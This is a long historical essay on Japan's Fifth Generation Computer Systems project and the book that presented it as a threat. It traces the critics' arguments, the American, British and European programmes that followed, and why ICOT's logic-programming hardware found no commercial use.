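# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project and the Western Response

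## Japan's plan and the book that presented it as a threat

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a ten-year Japanese research programme to build computers that reason from stored knowledge. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced it in October 1981, and a laboratory in Tokyo began the work in April 1982. A year later *The Fifth Generation*, a bestseller by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, presented the project as a challenge to American leadership in computing and called for a national response. The United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programmes at about the same time.

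Japan's industrial record gave the announcement weight. In *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, Steven Schlossstein (1983) told readers of the Dallas Morning News that Japan was by then the world's largest carmaker, built more than half the world's television sets and dominated the market for 64K memory chips. Schlossstein, who had worked in Japan for a Wall Street firm, gave much of the credit to industrial policy, through which the ministry MITI singled out strategic industries and concentrated national effort on them. The computer scientist Brian Gaines wrote in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that Japan's success in cars and semiconductors made its plans for high technology credible.

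The respect came with a complaint that Japan took its science from abroad and gave little back, and many Japanese agreed. In *Report*, Ehud Shapiro (1992) quoted his own account of the project from ten years earlier, which said that it would refute accusations that Japan was "only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad" and that the Japanese planned to share the results with researchers everywhere. Feigenbaum thought the same sensitivity explained why the Japanese chose the European programming language Prolog over Lisp, which most American AI researchers used. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalled that the Japanese chose Prolog because "they didn't care if they imitated Europeans".

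### What MITI announced

MITI launched the plan at an international conference it sponsored in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the plan joined national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Tohru Moto-oka called the keynote paper "Challenge for Knowledge Information Processing Systems" in the conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. The planners chose "fifth" because they counted four earlier generations of computers, starting with vacuum tubes.

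*The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an abridged excerpt from the book printed in the magazine Creative Computing, describes what the planners promised. The government expected to contribute about $450 million over the decade and expected the participating companies to match that sum or perhaps double it. (A matching share from industry would bring the total to about $900 million, close to Feigenbaum's later figure of about $1 billion.) The planners hoped to build machines that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. *Outline of the Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project and ICOT activities* (1989), by ICOT, the Tokyo laboratory, divides the schedule into an initial stage of three years, an intermediate stage of four and a final stage of three.

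The planners hoped such machines would increase productivity in farming, fishing and services, where it had been hard to raise, and help an ageing society. They also wanted "bargaining power" abroad. Gaines added a commercial reason. Chip factories were producing more computing power each year, and he thought that in the long run only household consumers could absorb it. Most households would never learn to program, so they would need computers they could simply talk to. The list of research topics follows from that need.

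The laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), opened on 14 April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had resigned from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory to run it, a startling step in a country where lifetime employment was the norm. He borrowed about 40 researchers for three years at a time, nearly all from eight electronics firms, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, and insisted that they all be under 35. When his hardware group proposed building a first prototype in two years, he told them to do it in eighteen months.

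Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited in August 1982 and found the staff sharing long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a machine elsewhere. More equipment was on its way. Some of the firms had joined unwillingly, and a minority of the researchers shared their employers' view that the project would embarrass Japan. McCorduck recalled in *This Could Be Important* (2019), her memoir, that managers at Hitachi said MITI had "made them do it" and that they would rather follow IBM, while NEC was determined to make the project succeed. The project seemed to her "terribly fragile". Her account differs considerably from the picture of a nation acting in unison, although she and Feigenbaum did the most to publicise the challenge.

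Much of the press also confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate one that MITI was funding, as Gaines complained. The other project, begun in January 1982, was to build a very fast machine for scientific arithmetic, and it was the one aimed directly at the American supercomputer makers. ICOT's engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, which counts the conclusions a machine draws rather than the arithmetic it does. They wanted a single-processor machine running at 30,000 inferences per second by December 1983 and, eventually, a parallel machine capable of a billion, about 33,000 times as many.

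### Expert systems, logic programming and parallel hardware

The project joined two lines of research that began outside Japan. One was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying a large set of hand-written if-then rules. Brian Pankuch (1984), in *The Fifth Generation*, a review for chemistry teachers, contrasted this set of rules, called a knowledge base, with a database. A database might hold the known facts about a molecule, while a knowledge base would also hold what a chemist learns in graduate school and in practice about how to use those facts. DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum's group built at Stanford, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data, and by Pankuch's account it outperformed the people who designed it.

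Getting the rules from specialists was the slow part. A "knowledge engineer" had to work through a real problem with a specialist. The specialist usually began with the textbook method, but a program based on it usually worked badly. The engineer then had to watch what the specialist actually did, including when he ignored the textbook. Pankuch reported that many people in the field thought this job would need to be automated before expert systems could spread widely.

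The other line was logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had developed and which programmers used through Prolog. In most languages a programmer writes a sequence of instructions. In Prolog the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here is a very small expert system for a garage:

```
dim_lights(car12).
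silent_engine(car12).
flat_battery(Car) :- dim_lights(Car), silent_engine(Car).
```

In plain English, car 12 has dim headlights, its engine will not turn over, and any car with both problems has a flat battery. Nobody has told the computer that car 12 has a flat battery. If a mechanic asks which cars have flat batteries, the computer finds the rule whose conclusion matches the question and then treats the rule's conditions as new questions. It looks for cars with dim headlights, then checks which of those have engines that will not turn over. Car 12 meets both conditions, so the computer returns car 12. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes this operation as logical inference using knowledge bases, and ICOT's researchers considered it the core of future knowledge processing.

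With three lines the work is trivial. With thousands of rules, each question can branch into many more, and a conventional computer has to follow the branches one step at a time. But the garage rule means the same thing whether the computer checks the lights or the engine first. One processor could search for dim lights while another searches for silent engines, and others could try any further rules about flat batteries. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in an otherwise hostile review of the book for The New York Review of Books, clearly described hardware that would exploit this by running each step as soon as its data were ready, with many steps running at once. This was a reasonable case for parallel machines, but extra processors only draw conclusions faster from the rules they have, and somebody still has to supply those rules.

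### The argument of *The Fifth Generation*

The book began in early 1982, when Feigenbaum told McCorduck by telephone that the Japanese were putting large resources into AI. Within weeks, her agent had sent a proposal to sixteen publishers and arranged an auction. Books about Japanese superiority in manufacturing were selling well, and McCorduck acknowledged that this helped. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he had wanted to reach, among others, the members of Congress and officials who would have to fund AI research. He put total circulation at about 500,000 copies, including unauthorised translations.

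Feigenbaum and McCorduck began by arguing that knowledge would make nations rich in future, as land, labour and capital had in the past. They drew on the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had forecast a "postindustrial" society organised around theoretical knowledge. They also pointed to farming, which had needed nearly 40 percent of American workers to feed the country in 1900 but only 3 percent by the 1980s. Labour economists expected factory work to shrink in the same way, from 25 percent of the workforce to about 5. Almost everyone else would handle information or provide services, so a country that made those people more productive would pull ahead. Japan, which had few natural resources, was their example of wealth without oil or land.

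They then claimed that machines would turn this knowledge into a product. Expert systems already matched human specialists at certain narrow tasks. They compared AI to the motor car in 1890, when there were a few hand-built vehicles on the road and no Henry Ford, and said Japan proposed to take Ford's role. Whoever held the technology, they wrote, would have an "unequivocal advantage" in trade and in war. This claim is much stronger than the one about the changing workforce and does not follow from it. Knowledge can be the main source of wealth even when several countries make the machines and everyone buys them, which is more or less what had happened with cars.

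They also wrote that Japan had a plan and that the United States "has no such plan". The United States did lack a single national blueprint, but the comparison was misleading about effort, because DARPA, the research arm of the US Defense Department, had paid for much of American AI. Weizenbaum estimated that DARPA had spent around $500 million on computer research over the years, slightly more than the Japanese government expected to spend on the Fifth Generation project in a decade.

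*The Fifth Generation* gave the United States a lead of two to three years, according to "The great race", an August 1983 review in The Christian Science Monitor, and warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". A lead shrinks at that rate only if the leader stands still while the follower keeps to schedule, and American researchers were still making progress. The book could fairly say that nobody was coordinating them.

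Feigenbaum and McCorduck concluded that the United States needed a national programme. They set out five options: muddle through, form industrial consortia, enter a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly preferred the laboratory.

Feigenbaum stood to gain from that conclusion. He had pioneered expert systems, DARPA had long funded his group at Stanford, and he had helped to found two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics, that sold the technology. A national programme in knowledge engineering would have put public money into his speciality. This is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but not to dismiss it, and he also knew the Japanese researchers better than almost any other American. By McCorduck's account, the central idea of the Japanese plan was his own "knowledge principle", which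 holds that intelligent behaviour comes from a great deal of specific knowledge and not from reasoning power alone. He may have overrated the plan because it agreed with him rather than because he stood to profit.

### What the critics attacked

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and a colleague of Feigenbaum's at Stanford, accepted more of the argument than most critics did. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and that the Japanese would very probably manage it. He objected to the claim that intelligent machines would follow within ten years, because some of the project's goals needed common sense, the ordinary background knowledge that lets a person see what is relevant in a new situation, and nobody knew how to put that into a program. When he visited ICOT and asked who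 was working on the problem, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that engineers on a three-year loan from computer companies were the right people for it, and pointed out that fundamental discoveries cannot be scheduled.

Feigenbaum's knowledge principle offers a partial answer. DENDRAL had no common sense and was useful all the same, because chemistry is a narrow subject and its rules can be written down. If the aim had been a large collection of DENDRALs, McCarthy's objection would have lost much of its force. But the planners had promised machines that hold conversations and interpret pictures, and there the objection seems right. A conversation can turn to anything. (McCarthy had an interest here too. Common sense was his own field, and he was telling readers that it was the important one.)

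Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT and had become the best-known critic of AI within computer science, used the field's history to attack the same claim. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written that "machines that think, that learn and that create" already existed, and that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Twenty-five years later the Japanese were promising roughly what Simon and Newell had said was nearly done. The comparison touched Feigenbaum directly, since Simon had supervised his thesis. Failed forecasts are a good reason to discount a ten-year promise from the same field, though they don't show that it will fail. By 1983, as McCarthy acknowledged, expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for. The two reviewers largely agreed on hardware. Weizenbaum expected some remarkable Japanese machines, though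 "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

Weizenbaum also objected to the purpose of an American programme. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said there were compelling reasons for one apart from defence, but he could find only defence reasons in the forty pages that followed. He disliked the future they described, with its mechanical doctors and a "geriatric robot" that would listen to old people's stories without tiring of them. His review opened by inviting readers to imagine Goebbels saying a passage from the book, which made the rest of his criticism easier to dismiss.

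Feigenbaum and McCorduck did dismiss it. In an exchange of letters with Weizenbaum that the same paper printed in December 1983, they called him "the Torquemada of computing" and explained that the robot had been a joke. They did not address the promises of 1958 or the question about defence. They also gave no source for their statement that the mathematician John von Neumann had written a long argument against machine intelligence. Weizenbaum believed that no such argument existed.

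*The Fifth Generation* already contained a better reply to McCarthy and Weizenbaum. Feigenbaum and McCorduck knew that many American observers were sceptical, and they wrote that even partial success would put Japan far in front in the information business. Schlossstein took them to be saying that the spin-offs for telecommunications, robotics and defence would be enormous even if the project missed its goals. This answers both critics, because neither had shown that the project would produce nothing. But if the talking, reasoning machine is no longer required, the case depends on how valuable the by-products would be and on whether Japan could keep them to itself, and the Japanese had said they meant to share their results.

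"We have resisted calling this a crisis for the United States," Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote. They preferred to treat the challenge as an opportunity to join the Japanese and others in a common adventure, and a joint venture was among their five options. A writer in COMPUTE! (1983) thought the book was a call to arms, not a scare story meant to justify trade barriers. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck followed their talk of opportunity with "In the end, we have no choice", and others described the competition in starker terms. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a New Zealand review by Neil Birss, quoted the British electronics manufacturer Clive Sinclair's endorsement of the book: "If we lose, we are out of the game." McCarthy ridiculed such talk, in which only one computer industry could survive, "theirs or ours".

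Reviewers disagreed about what remedy Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted. Birss and Weizenbaum both took them to be asking for something on the scale of the space programme. McCarthy, in the full text he wrote for Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), found them "properly cautious" on the point and explained why a moon-landing project was the wrong model. He argued that Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the start and could cut whatever was not in it, but that doing the same in AI would be disastrous because nobody could yet say which research would lead to intelligent machines. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money, and he feared that a single government plan would go to whichever group had the best political skills. He also did not think American industry was in good health, and joked that a forty-person American team that matched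 the output of the country's schools would have twenty engineers and twenty lawyers. He welcomed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies were funding themselves.

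## The four Western programmes and what they owed to Japan

All four Western programmes existed, at least on paper, before *The Fifth Generation* had many readers. The main events came in this order:

- October 1981: MITI presented its plan in Tokyo, with a British government mission in the audience. That autumn Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, asked his director for a large new research budget.
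- Early 1982: American computer executives met in Orlando, Florida, to discuss a joint research company, which became MCC.
- September and October 1982: Kahn finished his first written proposal, and a British committee under John Alvey delivered its report.
- December 1982: the US Justice Department informally cleared MCC, and European governments approved a pilot phase of ESPRIT.
- April 1983: the British government announced the Alvey programme.
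- Mid-1983: Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book was in the shops and the review pages.
- September to December 1983: MCC opened, DARPA issued its plan for Strategic Computing and Congress voted the money.
- 1984: the European Community adopted the full ESPRIT programme in February, and the first full-scale contracts followed over the next year.

None of the four programmes therefore began because of the book. Two funding decisions, the vote in Congress and Europe's adoption of the full ESPRIT programme, came after it, and its influence is clearest in Congress. Whether the Japanese project itself caused the programmes is harder to determine, and the answer differs for each.

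### MCC

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was among the first Americans to become alarmed. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled, and he wrote to the presidents of the computer companies. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the DARPA programme, say that his alarm was part of the reason William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called the Orlando meeting. Norris said the need to cooperate "stems principally from the Japanese threat". He had also proposed, without success, banning Japanese graduate students from American universities.

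Clifford's *Dreaming Up the Future Computer* lists thirteen members of MCC: five computer makers (Control Data, Digital Equipment, Honeywell, NCR and Sperry), four chip makers (Advanced Micro Devices, Mostek, Motorola and National Semiconductor), and Allied, Harris, Martin Marietta and RCA. Roland and Shiman count nineteen at the opening in September 1983. Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and each company then paid for whichever research programmes it wanted. For three years only the companies that had paid for a programme could use its patents. MCC took no government money for many years, although its first president, Bobby Ray Inman, had directed the National Security Agency and been second in command at the CIA. He set it up in Austin, where the University of Texas had offered land.

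Of MCC's four programmes, only Alpha-Omega, a ten-year effort in advanced computing that included AI, resembled the Fifth Generation project. The others dealt with writing software faster, designing chips by computer and packaging chips. These were problems for companies already losing to Japan in ordinary products. The three American firms still making 64K memory chips in volume lost a combined $46.5 million on them in 1982. Worry about Japanese competition had already led to a Pentagon chip programme in 1979 and an industry fund for university research in 1982. Japan was a real cause of MCC's creation, but its chips probably mattered more than its plans for reasoning machines.

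A Senate aide told Clifford that IBM's moves into new markets might also have stirred interest in MCC. Neither IBM nor AT&T joined, and IBM's electronics revenue, nearly $29 billion, almost equalled that of the thirteen members combined.

Rivals who did research together risked an antitrust suit, in which a court could award three times the damage suffered. The Justice Department's informal approval did not remove that risk. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited a registered research venture's liability to the actual damage. By 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered, according to Roland and Shiman. The Act may have mattered more than anything MCC built. MCC's members put in about $300 million over eight years, during which many companies left and others joined. Fourteen companies spun out of MCC before it closed in 2000.

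### Strategic Computing

Kahn would probably have made his proposal without Japan. He believed that the lean 1970s had left university computer research with more people and ideas than money, and that chips, parallel machines and AI were all ready for a push. He took this view to Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, in the autumn of 1981, and Roland and Shiman treat the overlap with the Tokyo conference as a coincidence. (DARPA had commissioned their history and then withdrew its funding, so they had little reason to flatter the agency.)

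In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn used Japan to justify the programme, claiming that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. In his next draft, of May 1983, he cited the Soviet Union instead but kept the same three areas of research. He could hardly have made that change if Japan had been the reason for the programme.

Cooper brought Japan back into the argument when he went to Congress, which helped DARPA get the money for a plan it already had. He had visited Japan and come home thinking that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had gone there specifically to collect material for the argument. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told him to spend substantially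 more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Roland and Shiman attribute much of the alarm in Congress to *The Fifth Generation*, and Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee, where he recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. This is the best evidence that the book affected policy, but Battista's examples were cars and microchips, which he would have known about without a book on AI.

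Cooper also thought that Congress would pay for weapons more readily than for research. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan around three applications, one for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country, scout a target and report back. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help with tasks ranging from navigation to tactics. The Navy would get a battle management system to estimate the enemy's strength, propose strikes, simulate them and explain its advice.

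*Strategic Computing* (1983), the resulting DARPA plan, gives an example of why officers might want such things. A computerised radar was supposed to follow any aircraft, however it manoeuvred. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and have it flown out. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot, and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

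All three applications depended on expert systems. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, repeats their account that DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the target required about fifteen times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed.

Speed was the easier half, because engineers knew several ways to build faster machines. Getting the rules from specialists was still slow. MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for medical diagnosis, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA knew this and hoped to streamline the process, so it hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to write general-purpose software into which engineers could load the knowledge for any application. These were Feigenbaum's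 two companies (IntelliCorp was IntelliGenetics under a new name), so some of the public money did reach his speciality.

The general-purpose system never came. Saul Amarel, who ran the DARPA office in the middle of the decade, concluded that there was no "single universal mechanism for problem solving", because the right method depended on the problem and on how the engineers had represented it. Large rule sets also became hard to understand, because adding a rule can affect when the existing ones apply. As late as 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading expert-systems researcher, wrote that the field had no theory for enlarging such systems "without loss of intelligibility of performance". DARPA had lowered its expectations years earlier. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in 1987, moved to end both companies' contracts, and the teams building the applications wrote narrower software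 of their own.

The Army's vehicle had a different problem, since rules were little use until it could see. It could distinguish tarmac from dirt quite well with its cameras until trucks tracked dirt onto the road. Shadows also caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the surface. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to pass demonstrations and increasingly built what each one required, at the expense of more general abilities. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, had warned in a 1984 Defense Department review that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable".

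A good deal survived all the same. Strategic Computing paid for several parallel computers, among them the Connection Machine, built by a new company called Thinking Machines. The company went bankrupt in 1994, partly because its machines were so hard to program, but Roland and Shiman credit the programme with proving that parallel computing worked. DARPA then turned the approach to scientific calculation and dropped machine intelligence as the goal. The programme also supported MOSIS, a service that let researchers send in a chip design electronically and get working chips back within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. (MOSIS dated from 1979, so Japan's project can't take credit for its existence.)

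The clearest success for AI was DART, a program for planning military transport and supply. *ARPA and SCI* summarises Roland and Shiman as saying that DART saved the Defense Department more money in the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director at the time went further and said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI, though he was judging his own agency's work. But like DENDRAL, DART succeeded in a narrow subject, in this case logistics.

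### Alvey

Britain's programme had the most direct link to Tokyo. The Japanese had invited Britain to take part in their project, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, civil servants and businesspeople to the conference to look into it. ICL, the main British computer maker, was negotiating with Fujitsu at the time to secure its survival. The mission judged from those talks that companies could collaborate only in narrow areas, and that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach than to join the project.

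The government then appointed a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom. The abstract of *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) gives the Japanese programme as the only reason for the committee. When Lord Trefgarne announced the British programme in the House of Lords on 28 April 1983, he said that the British industry had asked for the inquiry because it was worried about foreign competition (Hansard, 1983). These accounts can both be true, because the Japanese programme gave an industry that wanted help an occasion to ask for it.

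The programme would cost £350 million over five years. Universities would do £50 million of the research, fully funded by the state. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half, bringing the state's share to £200 million. Alvey's committee had wanted the state to cover 90 percent of some company projects, but ministers refused, arguing that a firm paying only a tenth might do research for its own sake. Companies had to share results with their project partners and license them to others on reasonable terms. The research was pre-competitive, meaning that rivals could share it because it came before any product they would sell against each other. The four subjects were chip-making, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the ways people and computers communicate. Only the last two were close to ICOT's work. A small directorate under Brian Oakley, a senior research administrator,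 ran the programme.

Some of the debate does not fit the idea of an emergency. Trefgarne said that the £200 million would not add to the departments' existing budgets. Asked what Japan was spending, he had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report, but was sure the sum was "fairly substantial". Asked about working with the Japanese, he said that this was not part of the present plans. The opposition's Lord Bruce congratulated a government that disliked state intervention on its conversion to public funding. That conversion is a central question of Keliher's doctoral thesis on the programme, *Policy-making in information technology* (1987). The Japanese project explains much of the conversion, since it let ministers present the spending as a response to another government's intervention.

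Companies and universities were keen, and by April 1984 the directorate had received over 200 applications, as the minister Kenneth Baker reported in Hansard (1984). From 1988 the government gradually cut the funding. Alvey did not secure the independent British industry that ministers had hoped for. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the firms that had lent researchers to ICOT, bought 80 percent of ICL. ICL had been in trouble before Alvey began, and five years of shared research was never likely to decide its future, but ministers had announced competitiveness as the programme's aim.

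### ESPRIT

The European Commission was seeking a common policy on information technology before anyone in Brussels had heard of the Fifth Generation, and it put a strategy to the member governments in 1979. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, then brought together the heads of twelve large electronics companies, including Siemens, Philips, Thomson, Olivetti and ICL, and ESPRIT grew out of those talks. The companies were losing ground to both American and Japanese firms, and each national market was too small to support the research they thought they needed.

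After the pilot phase, governments approved about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) for the first five years, half from the Community and half from the participants. Each project had to include companies from at least two member states. The programme covered chips, software, advanced information processing, office systems and factory automation, a much wider range than ICOT's. British firms were already taking part in April 1983, when Trefgarne assured the Lords that Alvey's money was separate.

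Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, gave Japan more credit. He wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that the Commission established ESPRIT in response to the Tokyo conference, and that the government delegations went home convinced that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research. The dates suggest that ESPRIT did not originate with the conference, though the conference may well have made governments readier to pay for it. Japanese companies had been forming research consortia since 1956, so the method was not new in 1981.

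Treleaven thought the project's main effect outside Japan was to establish collaborative research in Europe. Before 1981, he recalled, European universities and companies had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Ten years later, governments normally funded the field through shared, pre-competitive research, and his own university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven was well placed to see the change, but he also belonged to the research community that gained from it. Three years into both programmes, however, Guy and Arnold (1987) remarked in a study for the United Nations, *Global Trends in Microelectronic Components and Computers*, that universities and industry were still not known for constructive exchanges. They were discussing new software methods. The two accounts are compatible if collaboration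 took most of the decade to become a habit. Neither account suggests that collaboration made European computer companies stronger.

### What each side spent

Japan's project cost ¥54.15 billion in the end, or about $417 million. The table compares rough yearly averages for Japan and the Western programmes, converted at $1.50 to the pound and $0.80 to the ECU. The Alvey and ESPRIT figures are planned spending.

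| Programme | Public money per year | Company money per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | $40 million | staff on loan |
| MCC, first eight years | none | $38 million |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | $100 million | none in the budget |
| Alvey, first five years | $60 million | $45 million |
| ESPRIT, first five years | $120 million | $120 million |

The three Western public programmes together spent about seven times as much a year as the Japanese project they were supposed to answer. This exaggerates the difference, because Alvey and ESPRIT also covered chips and general software, which Japan paid for through other projects. But the exchange rate used understates it, because the figure of $417 million for the Japanese project assumes about 130 yen to the dollar, a rate of the early 1990s. At the 1983 rate of about 240, the same yen were worth about $225 million,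 half of the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said the Japanese government would contribute.

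## How much of the fear was justified

The fear of the Fifth Generation project rested on four claims. The first was that Japan would build the machines it had announced. The second was that knowledge-based systems, meaning expert systems and other programs that reason from stored knowledge, would dominate computing by the 1990s. The third, made by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, was that leadership in such systems would bring industrial dominance. The fourth, which many people believed, was that Japan was a serious rival in computing generally, whatever happened to the project. The fourth claim was right. Japan also built most of the hardware it had planned, but hardly anyone wanted it.

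### What ICOT built

By 1992 ICOT had a single-processor workstation called PSI, five versions of a parallel computer called PIM, and a language, KL1, for programming the parallel machines. Its researchers had also written a complete operating system in KL1. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), a review of the results by Feigenbaum and fellow American AI researcher Howard Shrobe, gave the system's speed as 150 million logical inferences a second, within the range ICOT had planned.

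Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of ICOT's research centre, gave the target as 100 million to a billion inferences a second, according to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). ICOT's result was near the bottom of that range, but it was still a large advance. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren recalled that the best Prolog systems managed 40,000 inferences a second when Japan announced its plan. ICOT improved on that by a factor of about 3,700.

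A logical inference is, roughly, one use of one rule or fact. In the garage program described earlier, the computer needs three inferences to conclude that car 12 has a flat battery. It applies the rule, finds the fact about the headlights and finds the fact about the engine. At 150 million inferences a second, ICOT's machine could in principle have reached that conclusion 50 million times a second, but it would still have had no information about cars beyond that rule and those two facts. A corroded battery cable can cause the same two symptoms, and greater speed would not have prevented the machine from wrongly diagnosing a flat battery.

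The improvement was also a little smaller than it appears from the figures. When one rule fails, Prolog goes back and tries another. KL1 cannot go back once it has chosen a rule, so programmers have to write any search through alternatives themselves. Warren therefore counted an inference in KL1 as slightly less powerful than one in Prolog.

Speed helped when people could write down everything the computer needed to know, as in mathematics. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) describes a theorem-proving program that settled open problems. One took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on one such processor. Three hours on 256 processors is 32 days of computing, so very little of the extra hardware was wasted. ICOT also demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, chip design and molecular biology, but none went into regular use. In 1984, John McCarthy had correctly predicted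 that the engineers would manage the parallel hardware and that it would not lead to intelligent machines.

### What the foreign evaluators thought

ICOT held a closed workshop on 3 June 1992 to collect opinions of the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the overseas guests as researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" it, an unusual choice of evaluators. Shapiro (1992), one of the speakers, called them the "Logic Programming Mafia". He wrote that they stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the two MITI officials present to extend ICOT's life. He conceded that so much agreement might mean the opinions were sensible.

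Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician, judged the project "an outstanding success" in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). He had known its leaders since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at the 1981 Tokyo conference. He was most impressed by the amount of parallel software that ICOT had written in about two and a half years, which he took as proof that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude". But he did not compare ICOT with a team writing the same programs in another language, so his claim is only an impression.

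Alain Michard, of the French computing institute INRIA, had never dealt directly with ICOT's researchers before that week. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he admired the parallel machine and its language but was much less impressed by the applications. He thought they were well made but did not show what ICOT's system added, because other groups had built similar ones on ordinary computers. Hervé Gallaire had long known the project and had run ECRC, a European laboratory doing much the same research. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he called the scientific success beyond dispute, but he had expected to see the technology in use by the end and found little sign of it.

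Most of these people worked in logic programming and wanted ICOT to continue, so their criticism carries more weight than their praise. Much of it concerned the hardware. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had collaborated with ICOT for years, asked in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992) whether knowledge-based systems ran faster on special-purpose hardware than on general-purpose machines, and answered "NO". Keith Clark, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), wondered whether ICOT had needed to build five parallel machines. Tick, in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), observed that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

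### Why companies did not adopt the machines

The trouble started with the decision to design computers around one kind of language, logic programming. Circuits made for logic programs ran them faster than ordinary circuits of the same date, but they took years to design and build, and ordinary chips kept improving. Furukawa estimated that the number of logic gates on a chip quadrupled every three years, or grew about a hundredfold in ten. Companies such as Sun and Intel could also spread the cost of a new processor over many sales, while ICOT was designing for a handful of laboratories.

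According to Warren, the latest general-purpose processors in 1992 ran logic programs at least as well as the PSI workstation. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to PIM if someone ported ICOT's software to them. Bibel still believed in specialised hardware but accepted that general-purpose machines might have caught up by the time a specialised one was ready.

ICOT's large programs needed ICOT's machines. A version of KL1 existed for ordinary Unix computers, but Furukawa considered it good enough only for learning the language, not for running big programs. A customer who wanted to try the software would therefore have had to buy unfamiliar hardware, retrain programmers and do without the programs the business already used. Few customers would do that, so programmers had little reason to write applications, and without applications customers had little reason to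 buy the machines. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blamed the manufacturers' disenchantment on this lack of useful applications and on a language outside the mainstream.

KL1 had also lost much of what made logic programming attractive. The original hope had been that the programmer would state the rules and the machine would divide up the work. In KL1 the programmer had to set out the parallel steps. Warren thought this suited only problems that needed enormous amounts of computing, and for those a sensible programmer would start with a fast, low-level language and not with logic at all. (He was developing a rival system that found the parallel steps automatically, so he had a stake in the question.)

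Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist, thought logic was the wrong foundation. In *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, Hewitt (2009) complained that logic programs were long-winded, hard to organise into large systems and slower than programs whose parts send each other messages. He also argued that deduction alone cannot run a system of many computers working at once, because nobody can deduce the order in which messages arrive. If two travellers ask for the last seat on a flight at the same instant, for example, the booking system must serve one of them first, and no set of facts about the flight determines which.

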